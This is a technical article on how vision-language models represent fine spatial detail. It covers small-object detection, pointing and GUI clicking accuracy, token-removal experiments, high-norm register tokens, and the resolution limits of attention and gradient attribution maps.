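Real photographs are harder for models than labels circled in red. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 72.4% correctly when given each photograph whole, and 83.5% when given an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles. Tiles raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 68.1% to 80.5%, while the highest token setting raised it only to 71.7%.

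For about half of the questions, Claude's software had not shrunk the photograph, and tiles still added 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku. Half of the target objects in V\*Bench measure at least 36 pixels across their shorter side, which is about 1.3 cells if the photograph is not shrunk. Claude can receive the average V\*Bench photograph at full size, because its 2,246 by 1,582 pixels need 4,617 visual tokens, just under the limit of the high-resolution tier. A model can therefore miss an object larger than a cell, even though it can read letters much smaller than one.

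Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, distinguish two reasons for such misses. An object may cover too little of the token grid, or the model may have too much to search and report in one answer. They measure the first with

$$S=\frac{ms}{t},$$

where m is the side of the object in original pixels, s is the factor by which the software resizes the picture, and t is the width of a token in the resized picture. On an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, a symbol of 74 pixels shrinks to about 13. With 32-pixel tokens, S is then 0.40.

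Shi and colleagues asked 12 models to list the centres of all instances of a given symbol, and counted a point as correct if it lay within half a symbol's width of a true centre. On simple test pictures, models found half of the symbols at values of S from below 0.3 to 1.28, depending on the model. The need for tokens is also falling quickly. Gemini 3.8 needed an S of 0.76 to find at least 90% of the symbols with at least 90% of its points correct, while Gemini 4, with the same number of tokens per picture, needed 0.29.

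The amount a model has to search and report also affects the share of symbols it finds. With the same S and the same number of tokens, Qwen3-VL found both symbols when there were two, but only 22% of them when there were 96. When Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one picture for GPT-5.6, keeping each symbol the same size in tokens, the share it found fell from 77% to 47%, although these pictures typically contained only four symbols.

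Cutting a drawing into parts can improve both conditions. Gemini 4 found 98% of the symbols in a set of architectural drawings when it received them in overlapping parts that gave every symbol an S of at least 1.5, compared with 85% when it received each drawing whole. But more tokens do not always help. On the 14 largest sheets, each symbol received more tokens in GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode than in a version shrunk to 1,600 pixels. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of symbols found with the share of its points that were correct, was 0.33 in high-resolution mode and 0.89 with the shrunk version.

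Models often answer wrongly without indicating that a detail was lost. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. In about half of these cases, both the Claude and the Gemini models answered that they could not tell when given the whole photograph. The Gemini models gave wrong answers with high stated confidence in 43% to 48% of cases, nearly all of the rest, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models.

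In another test, each model chose its own close-up by giving the coordinates of the region it needed. It then received that region, cut from the original image with a 20% margin on every side. This raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score to 83.0%, slightly above its result with tiles. Rough coordinates are good enough with such a margin, but clicking on a small icon requires much more precise ones.

### Why coordinates can be finer than the grid

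If the content of a cell is simple, even one number in its vector can fix a position inside it. Suppose a cell 48 pixels wide is black on the left and white on the right, with one vertical edge between them. If black counts as 0 and white as 1, and the edge is x pixels from the left side, the mean brightness is

$$b=\frac{48-x}{48}.$$

A mean brightness of 0.3 gives x = 48 × 0.7 = 33.6, so the edge runs through the 34th column of pixels. Moving the edge by one pixel changes the mean brightness by 1/48, or about 0.02, so a vector that preserves mean brightness to within 0.01 locates the edge to within about half a pixel.

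This works because the position of the edge is the only unknown. If the white part could be on the left instead, the same brightness could also mean that the edge is at 14.4 pixels, and the vector would need another number to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the cell is white except for two black dots of 4 by 4 pixels. The mean brightness is 1 − 32/2,304 = 0.986 wherever the dots are, as long as they do not overlap. Including the average horizontal and vertical positions of the black pixels in the vector would locate a single dot exactly, but for two dots it gives only their midpoint. Dots centred at (10, 10) and (38, 38) have the same midpoint, (24, 24), as dots at (10, 38) and (38, 10). The spread in each direction is also the same. To distinguish the two arrangements, the vector has to contain something that links the two directions, such as the average product of the horizontal and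 vertical positions, which is 772 for the first arrangement and 380 for the second.

A visual token can hold all of this information if the encoder has learned to compute it and merging preserves it. The more separate things a cell contains, the more numbers are needed to record their positions.

Neighbouring tokens can also help the model locate an object. Suppose a button 20 pixels wide lies across the border between two cells, with 5 pixels in the left cell and 15 in the right. If each token preserves how much of the button is in its cell, the model can work out that the button starts 5 pixels to the left of the border and ends 15 pixels to the right. For an object that fills several cells, only the tokens for the cells at its edges need this detail.

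The model then has to turn the position into text, such as "x=523, y=217". *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) points out that most models receive no explicit instructions for this step and must learn during training which digits to write for each token's grid position. The paper proposes adding tokens that state pixel coordinates directly and share position information with the corresponding patches, so the model can use them as reference marks.

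The format of the coordinates also limits how precisely a model can point. Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 999, so one step is 1.9 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 11 pixels on the architectural drawing. On the screen, this is still much finer than the model's 32-pixel cells.

### How accurately current models point

Shi and colleagues calculated how well a model could point if it knew only which cell contained the target. For a target that covers S cells across, with S no larger than 1, a correct point must lie within S/2 cells of the centre. Those points form a circle with an area of πS²/4 cells. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cell, no strategy can hit it more often than that:

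$$P(\text{hit})\le\frac{\pi S^2}{4}.$$

With an S of 0.29, the limit is 6.6%. Gemini 4 found 90% of the symbols at this size, so its visual tokens must encode positions far more precisely than the cell alone. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture with 33 by 33 cells, this would mean placing points within 4.5 pixels of the centres of symbols 9 pixels wide, in cells 31 pixels wide.

Shi and colleagues also tested pointing with a single dot, which newer models located to within about 1 pixel. Always answering with the centre of the correct cell would give an average error of 0.38 cell widths, or about 11 pixels with Claude's cells and 12 with GPT's. A single dot, like a single edge, is an easy case because the vector has little else to encode. On dense floor plans, GPT-6.1 correctly located 63% of the symbols and Claude Opus 5.5 located 51%, though these figures also count symbols the models never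 detected as errors.

Some pointing errors come from converting coordinates rather than from vision. Shi and colleagues let models zoom in repeatedly and then report all positions in the coordinates of the whole drawing. Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL counted the symbols about as accurately as they did with fixed tiles, but only 64% and 21% of their points, respectively, were close enough to a symbol. With fixed tiles, where software converted the coordinates, the shares were 95% and 70%. The models evidently saw many of the symbols but made mistakes when converting their positions.

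### Clicking on small things

Clicking on screen elements is the most common practical test of pointing, and many icons are smaller than the patch a token covers. *GUI-Actor* (2025) uses attention to choose a patch of the screen instead of writing coordinates. Its base model, Qwen2-VL, has patches of 28 by 28 pixels after merging, and it struggles with icons smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. If such a system always picked the right patch and clicked its centre, it would hit a randomly placed 10-pixel icon only (10/28)², or 13%, of the time. *GUI-Actor* suggests adding an offset that moves the click within the patch.

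*PixelOne* (2026) counts errors in the two steps separately. A system can choose a wrong token, either next to the target or far from it, or choose a correct token and then click on the wrong pixel inside it. Only the last kind of error comes purely from a lack of precision below the size of a token.

On ScreenSpot Pro, a set of targets in professional software, a 35-billion-parameter version hit 67.9% of the text targets but only 25.8% of the icons. Training it to also imitate another model's pixel-level predictions raised the scores to 73.1% and 29.1%, but did not narrow the gap between text and icons.

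Researchers disagree about why models struggle with icons. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test of navigating clinical software, classifies misses on very small targets as a separate type of failure and attributes them to the encoder's patches, because a small icon may have no token of its own. *GUI-G²* (2025) instead proposes that icons are harder than text because a model has to infer an icon's function from its shape, whereas a label states what a button does. On an easier set of screens, its model made 63 errors on icons and 19 on text.

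The single-dot results count against the first explanation as a general rule, since a dot has no token of its own either and newer models still locate it to within a pixel. But the error counts do not establish the second explanation, because icons are often smaller than labels as well as harder to interpret. A fair comparison would need icons and labels of the same size. Some of these results also come from older models, which may have been worse at locating things within a cell.

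Anthropic recommends asking Claude for the click point of a button in pixel coordinates, although one token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Its guide also describes uses such as locating form fields and the parts of charts, but gives no figures for the accuracy of these coordinates.

OpenAI warns that its models struggle with "precise spatial localization, such as identifying chess positions". Token size is unlikely to be the cause in the chess example. On a board 1,024 pixels wide, each square is 128 pixels wide and covers 4 by 4 of OpenAI's patches, so each piece spans several tokens. To identify a position, the model must assign up to 32 pieces to the right squares, which is more like listing 96 symbols than placing one dot. For tasks that need precise coordinates, OpenAI recommends the "original" setting, which preserves more pixels but doesn't reduce the number of pieces the model must track.

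## Does a token still describe the place it came from?

An attribution map with one score per visual token shows each score on that token's cell. If the highest-scoring cell shows the corner of a table, a viewer will conclude that the model took its evidence from that corner. That conclusion is justified only if the token still describes its own cell. The encoder's design does not guarantee this, because each patch can take in information from all the others in every layer.

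One part of the design does favour a match. Each layer adds its results to a vector instead of replacing it:

$$h_i^{\,l}=h_i^{\,l-1}+a_i^{\,l}+f_i^{\,l},$$

where $h_i^{\,l}$ is the vector at position i after layer l, $a_i^{\,l}$ is what attention collects from other positions, and $f_i^{\,l}$ comes from the small network that follows. The patch's own content therefore has a direct route to the last layer. But small additions accumulate. If each of 24 layers exchanged just 5% of a vector for material from elsewhere, only 0.95²⁴, or 29%, of the original would remain.

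Training determines how much mixing happens. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared image classifiers that average all their patch vectors with classifiers that use a class token, an extra vector that has no patch and collects information about the whole picture. Patch vectors stayed much more local in the classifiers with a class token.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the mixing between patches happened in the last layer. In a middle layer, one feature was active on the gravel in a photograph but not on the lizard sitting on it. The researchers also applied the classifier meant for the class token, without retraining it, to single patch vectors from the last layer. On average, it named the picture's category correctly 75.75% of the time, compared with 84.20% for the class token. Such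 a vector may still describe its own patch as well as the whole picture, since its hundreds of numbers can hold both kinds of information.

### Removing an object's tokens

A direct test in a vision-language model is to overwrite the visual tokens at an object's position after they leave the encoder and before they enter the language model. If the encoder's attention had spread information about the object across the whole image, the language model could recover it from the remaining tokens.

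Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, did this with LLaVA-1.5 and a related model, LLaVA-Phi. They chose photographs with one small object of a given kind, and kept only those in which the model recognised the object but stopped recognising it when noise covered it. This excluded pictures in which the model could guess the object from its surroundings. They replaced tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs, to keep the input similar to what the language model normally receives.

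For comparison, they also replaced random tokens, tokens with unusually long vectors, and the tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients of the answer's score as the input changes gradually from a neutral vector to the real one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong when the models described the picture or answered a question such as "What is on the bed?"

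| Tokens replaced (average number) | LLaVA-1.5, description | LLaVA-1.5, question | LLaVA-Phi, description | LLaVA-Phi, question |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Object (12.6) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 47.5 | 41.5 |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8 | 86.7 | 82.9 | 96.2 |
| Highest gradients (10) | 20.5 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Highest gradients (40) | 48.7 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 56.6 |
| Random (40) | 2.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
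| Unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Information about an object is concentrated in tokens near the object. Replacing the object's own tokens did more damage than replacing a similar number chosen by gradients, and replacing 40 random tokens did almost none. But two-thirds of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions still mentioned the object after all of its own tokens were replaced. The share fell to 28% when the adjacent tokens were replaced too. Either attention had copied some of the information into neighbouring tokens, or the outlines had missed parts of the object.

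LLaVA-1.5's results for descriptions may also rest on only 39 pictures, although 4,318 passed the filters. Every percentage except the random control's is a whole multiple of 1/39, which suggests a sample of that size. LLaVA-Phi's percentages do not have this regularity, and its results follow the same pattern as LLaVA-1.5's.

Testing one cell at a time is harder because, as *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) reports, removing a single visual token barely changes the output probabilities. The paper therefore removes 3-by-3 blocks. In one example, a token added 3.5 points to the score for "soup" in its own neighbourhood but only 0.3 points in the whole picture. Neighbouring tokens evidently repeat much of each other's content.

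### Fitting a mask to the grid

To decide which tokens belong to an object, two newer studies lay the object's outline on the token grid and count every cell that it overlaps by at least one pixel. This enlarges the object. If a square object w pixels wide lands at a random position on cells P pixels wide, the selected cells cover on average

$$\left(\frac{w+P-1}{w}\right)^2$$

times its area. In LLaVA-1.5, with its 14-pixel cells, the factor is 1.2 for an object 140 pixels wide, 2.1 for one 28 pixels wide and 3.7 for one 14 pixels wide. Adding one ring of adjacent cells to the smallest of these selects about 15 cells for an object with the area of one. For small objects, "removing the object" therefore already means removing some of its surroundings.

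Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, used this rule with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and with InternVL-3.5. Their test set contained 2,248 objects in everyday photographs. They again used the average ImageNet token as the replacement, and kept only objects that the models stopped detecting after software erased them and filled in the background. In one task the models named the objects in a picture, and in another they gave a box around a named object. The box score is the share of boxes whose IoU with the true box reaches a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

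| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-7B, boxes | LLaVA-7B, names | InternVL-3.5, boxes | InternVL-3.5, names |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Object, shrunk by one cell | 31.7 | 55.3 | 72.4 | 81.9 |
| Object | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Object, grown by one cell | 0.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| Highest gradients | 15.8 | 44.0 | 16.2 | 71.0 |
| Random | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |

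The gradient and random rows show the results of replacing 8% of the tokens in LLaVA-7B and 16% in InternVL-3.5, roughly as many as the object takes up. Replacing the object's own cells was enough to ruin most answers here, unlike in the LLaVA-1.5 results of Neo and colleagues. The objects here were larger on average, about 46 cells compared with 13 in that study, so a neighbouring cell could make up for less of the missing information.

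Growing the mask by a second ring changed little, since the scores were already close to their minimum. A mask shrunk by one cell had almost no effect on the scores, although it still removed the middle of the object. On average, this smaller mask left well over half of the object's cells in place, and it removed nothing from an object only two cells wide. The cells around the edge are therefore enough to name and box an object, but they may describe more than the edge, since attention may have added information about the whole object to them.

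In InternVL-3.5, each object appears in both the overview and the tiles. Replacing the object's tokens lowered the box score by 36.4 points when done only in the overview, 9.7 points when done only in the tiles, and 61.4 points when done in both.

### The box follows the tokens

Moving tokens is more revealing than removing them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen object tokens into the ring of cells around the object, and the predicted boxes grew by about one cell on each side, or two when the copies filled two rings. The language model evidently locates an object by the positions of the tokens that describe it.

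This is good indirect evidence that content and position usually match. If the encoder regularly moved an object's description several cells away, the boxes would move with it, but most of InternVL-3.5's boxes fit. The vectors seem to contain little information about where they came from. A linear classifier could read a token's row and column from the early layers of both encoders, but hardly from the last ones. After the projector, only the corners of the picture were distinguishable. The position became readable again inside the language model, most clearly at layer 12 of LLaVA-7B, so the model probably infers the layout from the order of the tokens.

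The match between a token and its place matters less within an object. Shuffling the tokens inside each object's mask left LLaVA-7B's box score at 35.3 but lowered InternVL-3.5's from 72.6 to 37.7, so InternVL-3.5's boxes do depend on the arrangement. Neither model got worse at naming objects, and LLaVA-7B named slightly more correctly (62.4%, up from 58.1%) when all the tokens in the picture were shuffled.

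### Left, right, in front, behind

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, tested whether a model needs an object's tokens to identify its position relative to another object. In 614 photographs, each showing two objects, they replaced object tokens with the same average ImageNet token and, as a control, replaced an equal number of random tokens. Even with the picture intact, LLaVA-7B answered only 24.8% of the four-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so the useful results come from Qwen2.5-VL.

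Replacing the first object's tokens reduced Qwen2.5-VL's box score for that object from 84.5 to 19.6, while the score for the second object hardly changed. But the model still gave the right relation between the objects 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.1% before. Growing the mask by one cell lowered the relation accuracy to 89.7% and the first object's box score to 2.6. Shrinking it by one cell left both almost unchanged, although this still replaced about half of the object's tokens.

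Liu and colleagues conclude that judging a relation requires a coarse layout rather than exact boundaries. However, the replacement tokens may have supplied that layout. A block of identical average tokens leaves a visible gap in the sequence where the object was, and if the model can still find the second object, it can use the gap to tell which side the first one was on. Replacing random tokens does not control for this, because scattered tokens do not form a gap with the object's shape. A better control would put the same gap somewhere else, such as on the opposite side of the second object. If the model's answers then changed to match the gap's new position, the original result would provide little evidence about where the encoder stores layout.

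### Features that fire away from their cause

The removal experiments concern whole objects, but position is a worse guide to more abstract content. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature is active, or "fires", only for one recognisable thing, such as a human face.

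Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it fires most strongly. Han and colleagues instead traced a feature's effective receptive field, the set of input patches that cause it to fire. They took the feature's value at one position and attributed it backwards through the encoder, layer by layer, in proportion to each position's contribution.

The patches where a feature fired often differed from its receptive field, the patches that caused it to fire. A feature labelled "despair" fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture caused it to fire. A heat map of the feature would highlight the floor. The researchers also put patches back into a blank image one at a time, starting with the most important. This restored the feature faster when they ranked the patches by the receptive field than when they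 ranked them by where the feature fired.

They also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. At layer 22, about 14% fired in places that did not match their cause, while before layer 9 such features were rare and involved only the class token. With 100 features per layer, the true share at layer 22 could easily be 8% or 22%, and the researchers acknowledge that the sorting is subjective. Most features at layer 22 still fired roughly where their cause was, and those that did not tended to stand for abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

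Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, report a more general drift of content from objects into backgrounds. They checked whether the patch whose vector was most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the picture's main object. It did in 39.8% of pictures for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, compared with 53.9% for a convolutional network trained the same way. They attribute the drift to training with one label or caption per picture, which rewards the encoder for describing the picture as a whole correctly but not for keeping content in its original position. In a small classifier, restricting attention to windows of nearby patches raised the share from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%.

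Even when background patches resemble the class token, a model may still rely on the object's own patches as evidence. In the vision-language models above, replacing random tokens, most of which show background, barely affected object naming. This resemblance mainly casts doubt on heat maps based on similarity to a vector for the whole picture.

### High-norm tokens and registers

A few tokens lose almost all connection to the place they came from. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports such tokens in DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without labels or captions. They were the roughly 2% of patch vectors whose norm, or length, was about ten times that of the others. They appeared in uniform areas such as sky or a blank wall, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours show. Only the three largest versions of the encoder produced them, and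 only after a third of the training.

Darcet and colleagues used simple linear models to test what these vectors contained. The models' predictions of a token's position were off by an average of 0.79 patches for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for high-norm tokens. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. But a linear classifier given a single high-norm token identified an aircraft's model 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the encoder reuses uninformative positions to store information about the whole picture.

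To remedy this, they gave the encoder a few extra vectors, called register tokens, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. Encoders trained with registers no longer had high-norm patch tokens. Some later papers, including the two on removing objects from LLaVA-1.5, also call the high-norm patch tokens "register tokens". Registers and high-norm patch tokens may not have exactly the same function, since *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links registers more with recognisable concepts and high-norm tokens more with structure and texture.

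Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens to a handful of neurons. By changing the activity of these neurons, they could move the tokens anywhere in the picture. When they moved the tokens onto misleading words written across a photograph, the words fooled CLIP in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%. Covering the words in the picture itself had about the same effect. A high-norm token therefore adds global information at its position and also loses most of the content of the patch beneath it.

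Studies disagree about how much attention these tokens receive in the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) counted three to five per picture and found that they received about seven times as much attention as the others. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that they received little attention and that the language model's attention was concentrated on other image tokens. The results may differ because the models do.

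In either case, naming objects and drawing boxes around them does not depend on high-norm tokens. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced these tokens in LLaVA-7B, its box score fell by only 0.3 points. High-norm tokens can still spoil an attention map. In a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3, Jiang and colleagues found bright spots on irrelevant background where the encoder had high-norm tokens. Moving the high norms to an extra token removed the spots and left the average benchmark score unchanged at 46.2.

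However, a clean attention map is not necessarily correct. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that if the class token takes its information mainly from the registers, its attention to the patches may look tidy but explain little. Registers also did not stop the drift into backgrounds. With them, OpenCLIP's most similar patch fell inside the object's box in 37.6% of pictures, slightly less often than without them.

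### How many cells off?

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how stable positions are. They cut two crops from the same picture, one shifted by a single patch down and to the right, so that most patches contained the same pixels in both. They then compared where attention fell on those shared patches, measuring the average distance, in patches, that the attention would have to move to turn one map into the other. If half of it moved by two patches and the rest did not move, the distance would be 1.

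| Encoder | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|:---|---:|---:|
| DeiT3 | 0.38 | 5.97 |
| DINOv2 | 0.61 | 6.96 |
| CLIP L/14 | 1.33 | 4.41 |
| CLIP L/14, 336-pixel input | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| CLIP B/16 | 2.50 | 5.39 |
| SigLIP 2 | 3.75 | 7.18 |

These distances probably overstate how far content moves. Attention can shift from one eye of a cat to the other while the vector for each eye still describes its own patch. The high figure for SigLIP 2, the family Qwen3-VL's encoder starts from, therefore casts more doubt on its attention maps than on its patch vectors.

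A second experiment by Ro and colleagues supports this reading. They used sparse autoencoders to split features into those that stayed in place when the crop shifted and those that moved. A linear model then assigned a category to every pixel from the patch vectors. Removing the features that moved barely changed SigLIP 2's average IoU, from 35.6 to 35.4, while removing the features that stayed in place lowered it to 16.9.

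A token's position is a fair guide, with an error of about one cell, for naming an ordinary object or drawing a box around it. Most of the damage in the removal experiments came from removing the object's own cells and the first ring around them. Abstract features, and anything that depends on the whole picture, can appear in tokens at any position. A high-norm token's position is almost no guide to its content, and the probe's error of 5.09 patches would be about 70 pixels with 14-pixel patches.

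After 2 by 2 merging, an error of 1.5 patches is only 0.75 of a cell, although it covers the same distance in the picture. But averaging could let a high-norm token spoil a whole cell. If one of nine patch vectors is ten times as long as each of the others, it contributes more to the average than the other eight combined, unless the model rescales the vectors first.

In the encoder-free Gemma 4, every visual token starts out matching its cell. But the language model mixes information between positions, with or without an encoder before it. Neo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of apples and decoded its later-layer vectors at background positions. They found number words, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced the visual tokens at those positions, the number words still appeared and the model's description did not change. A map drawn from the later layers can therefore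 place content where the picture doesn't show it, even if every token matched its cell at the input.

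## How small a region can an explanation single out?

A map with one score per visual token cannot show which part of a token's cell mattered, even if each token described exactly its own cell. Some attribution methods score smaller units, down to single pixels, but a finer map is not necessarily more accurate.

### What each method scores

When a model writes a word, each attention head gives every visual token a weight, and the simplest attribution maps average these weights over heads and layers. Attention rollout also counts indirect routes, in which one token passes information to a second and a later layer attends to the second. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, give the rule as

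$$R_l=\tfrac12(A_l+I)\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I,$$

where $A_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged.

The logit lens passes the hidden vector at a visual token's position through the model's output layer to see which words that vector makes most likely. Removal methods replace a token and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. None of these methods can score anything smaller than a visual token, because the language model receives nothing smaller.

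The encoder has a vector for every patch until the model merges them. In Gemma 3, merging reduces 4,096 positions to 256. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of this encoder, so each of the autoencoder's 8,192 features has a value at all 4,096 positions.

A gradient measures how fast the answer's score changes as a pixel changes, so every pixel gets its own value. Occlusion hides a small area, runs the model again and records how much the answer's score drops. The table shows how much of a 1,920 by 1,080 screenshot each explanation score covers in Gemma 3.

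| Method | What receives a score | Size in original pixels |
|:---|:---|---:|
| Attention, logit lens, token removal | Visual token (256) | 120 × 67.5 |
| Features inside the encoder | Patch vector (4,096) | 30 × 16.9 |
| Gradient | Pixel of the resized picture (802,816) | 2.1 × 1.2 |
| Occlusion | Any area the user covers | The user's choice |

### The limit for one score per token

Suppose the true evidence is a mark with an area of A pixels, and an explanation selects k whole cells of C pixels each. If these cells contain a pixels of the mark, the intersection over union is

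$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{a}{A+kC-a}.$$

If the mark lies inside one cell, selecting only that cell gives the highest IoU. Then a = A and k = 1, so the IoU is A/C, the mark's area divided by the cell's area. For a mark of 20 by 20 pixels in a cell of 87.3 by 90 pixels, the IoU is at most 400/7,857, or about 0.05, even if the attribution method makes no mistake.

The IoU is lower if the mark is centred on the point where four cells meet, because each cell then contains only 100 of the mark's pixels. Selecting one cell gives an IoU of 100/(C + 300), and selecting all four gives 400/4C, or 100/C. Selecting all four is better, but the IoU is still only a quarter of what it was for a mark inside one cell.

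| Cell in original pixels | Example | Best IoU, mark inside one cell | Best IoU, mark centred on four cells |
|---:|:---|---:|---:|
| 87.3 × 90 | Gemma 4, budget 280, screenshot | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 43.6 × 43.2 | Gemma 4, budget 1,120, screenshot | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 28 × 28 | Qwen2.5-VL, picture not resized | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Smaller cells raise the limit on IoU but make the mark more likely to cross a cell border. A randomly placed 20-pixel mark fits entirely inside one of the largest cells 62% of the time, but inside a 28-pixel cell only 10% of the time. Averaged over all positions, the best possible IoU with 28-pixel cells is about 0.31.

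When the mark crosses cell borders unevenly, the selection with the highest IoU may leave part of it out. Suppose 16 of the mark's 20 columns and 16 of its 20 rows fall in one 28-pixel cell. Selecting that cell alone gives an IoU of 0.28, although it misses more than a third of the mark. Selecting all four cells the mark touches covers it completely but gives an IoU of only 0.13.

The limit matters much less for large objects. With 44-pixel cells, the cells that a 200-pixel square touches cover about 1.5 times its area on average, so the IoU can be close to 0.7. The limit applies to token-level explanations because they reduce each visual token to one score. It doesn't apply to what the model can detect or where it can point, because the token itself contains many numbers.

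### Why smooth heatmaps mislead

Few published attribution maps look like a grid of rectangles. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of object localization, describes a common procedure of arranging the attention scores in a grid, enlarging it to the size of the picture by bilinear interpolation, and overlaying it on the picture. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does the same with the 14 by 14 grid of a vision transformer.

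Bilinear interpolation fills the space between four neighbouring cell centres with weighted averages of their scores. At a point a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down, the value is

$$(1-u)(1-v)\,s_{00}+u(1-v)\,s_{10}+(1-u)v\,s_{01}+uv\,s_{11}.$$

A weighted average cannot exceed the largest score in it, so the brightest point is always at the centre of a cell. If a 20-pixel mark sits in the top left corner of an 87 by 90 pixel cell, the brightest point is about 49 pixels from the mark's centre.

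The size of the bright spot is equally arbitrary, because it depends on the threshold. If one cell has a score of 1 and its neighbours have 0, the area above half the maximum is 61% of a cell. The area above 90% of the maximum is only 2%, or about 160 pixels in the largest cell of the table. A high threshold can therefore produce a spot smaller than the mark, even though the method measured only one number for all 7,857 pixels. This spot has an IoU of 0.41 with the mark if the mark is in the middle of the cell, and zero if it is in a corner. Drawing each score as a flat rectangle avoids suggesting precision that the method lacks.

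### Gradients on pixels

Pixel gradients escape the limit, but merging still affects them. When a model averages the patch vectors $v_i$ in a k by k block into a visual token t, a change in any one of them changes t by 1/k² as much. If y is the score of the answer and g its gradient with respect to t, every patch vector in the block receives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_i}=\frac{g}{k^2}.$$

In the larger Gemma 4 models, all nine patches of a block receive the same ninth of g. The gradient that comes back from the language model is therefore no finer than the cells. To get from patch vectors to a pixel x, the chain rule adds up the effects on all of them:

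$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}=\sum_{\text{blocks }b}\;\sum_{i\in b}\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{g_b}{k^2}.$$

Any difference between two pixels in the same cell must come from the encoder, through the terms $\partial v_i/\partial x$. With pixel shuffle, the projector has separate weights for each patch position in a block, so patches in the same block can receive different gradients.

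Multiplying each gradient by its patch vector can also separate the patches. In the earlier toy block, the vectors (4, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 0) give the amounts of black and red ink. If the answer depends only on black ink, g is (1, 0) and each patch's gradient is (0.25, 0). The products are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. They divide the cell's score exactly, because they add up to 2, the average's value for black ink. But attention may have moved content between patches before the averaging, so a patch's share need not come from its own pixels.

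The patch embedding also leaves a pattern in gradient maps. The embedding of a patch is $x_iE$, so the gradient on the patch's pixels is a weighted sum of the columns of $E$, and every patch uses the same columns. The toy matrix in the first section had two columns, one for average brightness and one for left-right contrast. A gradient map computed through that matrix can have different values on the left and right of a patch, but the patch's top and bottom rows always get the same values.

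Real encoders have hundreds of columns and usually no such strict limit, but the repeated patterns can show up as a grid. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computed gradient-based maps for a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The maps had visible patch borders and were often almost uniform within a patch, so their effective resolution was one patch.

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace another source of noise to the product rule. They treat each layer as a matrix L that depends on the layer's input, as attention weights do. Leaving out constants, the output is L(X)X, and its derivative has two parts:

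$$\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{what the layer does to its input}}+\underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{how the layer itself changes}}.$$

The second part can be much larger than the first. For example, a layer might take a single number x as input and have L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). Near x = 1, the output stays within about 1% of x, but its derivative swings between about −9 and 11. Wróbel and colleagues drop the second part and average the first over slightly rotated, shifted and noisy copies of the picture. On image classifiers, this gave more stable maps with less of a grid pattern.

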